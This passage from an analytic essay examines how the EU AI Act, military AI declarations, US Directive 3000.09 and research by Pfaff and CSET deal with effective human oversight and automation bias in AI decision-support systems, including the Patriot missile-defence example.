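These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to begin in August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only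 if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate provision applies to systems for public authorities. A hospital could therefore keep using an older system for years without these duties applying.

The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

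Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system, so a signature alone would not satisfy it. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not expressly require a trial of the people and the system together. A provider could warn users about automation bias and supply a working override button without knowing whether anyone would press it at the right moment. Green found that none of the policies he surveyed, including the Act's first draft, required such a trial before deployment. Because the Act requires oversight to be effective, regulators could demand evidence from such a trial, and the technical standards still in preparation could specify how to collect it.

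Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It requires at least two people to verify a match separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is a form of double judgement, but both people start from the system's proposed match, so the same misleading photograph may convince them both.

### Military rules and advice

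The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main international statement on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, is not legally binding. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to test the AI rigorously for well-defined uses. Neither commitment requires states to measure how many of the AI's errors their trained personnel catch.

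A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft of May 2025 calls for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, but defines these weapons as ones that can engage a target without human intervention. If an officer approves every strike that software recommends, the software probably falls outside this definition, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on each. Having a reviewer would therefore exempt most decision-support systems from the rules.

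The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them when they use force. It also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can readily understand. The testing requirement comes closer to requiring evidence, because a realistic test could include false targets that the crew has to recognise. But the directive doesn't set a rate at which crews must detect them, and it governs weapons, so software that only suggests targets may not be covered.

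Testing is harder still when nobody can say whether an output is correct. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, argues that reliability is a good basis for trusting software that identifies enemy vehicles, but a poor one for software that writes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. Because luck affects outcomes, a plan's success or failure doesn't prove whether the plan was good. He would instead judge the whole team of people and software by how well it fits the task and the environment.

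Pfaff describes three kinds of fit. The team should present the relevant information clearly, produce plausible explanations that can guide action, and revise its view as results come in. A staff using AI to predict an enemy attack would therefore ask whether the software had detected the important troop movements, whether its prediction explained those movements better than the alternatives, and whether the prediction changed when the troops turned back. Pfaff is giving his own opinion, not US policy.

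His proposal exposes a gap in premise 1, since people can't compare a system's reliability with their own when a task has no correct answers to count. But they can still become too confident in the system's fit. For example, a staff whose software has produced five successful plans may stop considering alternatives to the sixth. Fit is also harder to measure than accuracy. People need repeated feedback to judge it, and a missile-warning crew will not get that in the ten minutes before it must report.

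In a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) advise commanders to specify when, where and for what purpose their staff may use a decision-support system, because AI often fails in conditions unlike those in its training data. Under such a rule, the US Army might have authorised Patriot's automatic mode only during heavy missile attacks, when most missile symbols would have represented real missiles, and withdrawn that authorisation when many coalition aircraft were flying. The crews would not have had to assess the change in risk themselves with a minute to decide.

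Limiting a system's scope avoids some of its errors. CSET also recommends examining operators who take part in lethal operations, regularly recertifying the units that use these systems, and recording both software faults and users' mistakes. Like Pfaff's proposal, this is advice, not US policy. Whether recertification would supply the missing evidence depends on what the examiners test. They could ask a Patriot crew to explain automation bias, or show the crew 50 aircraft and missile tracks, some wrongly labelled, and count how many the crew identified correctly in the time it would have in combat.
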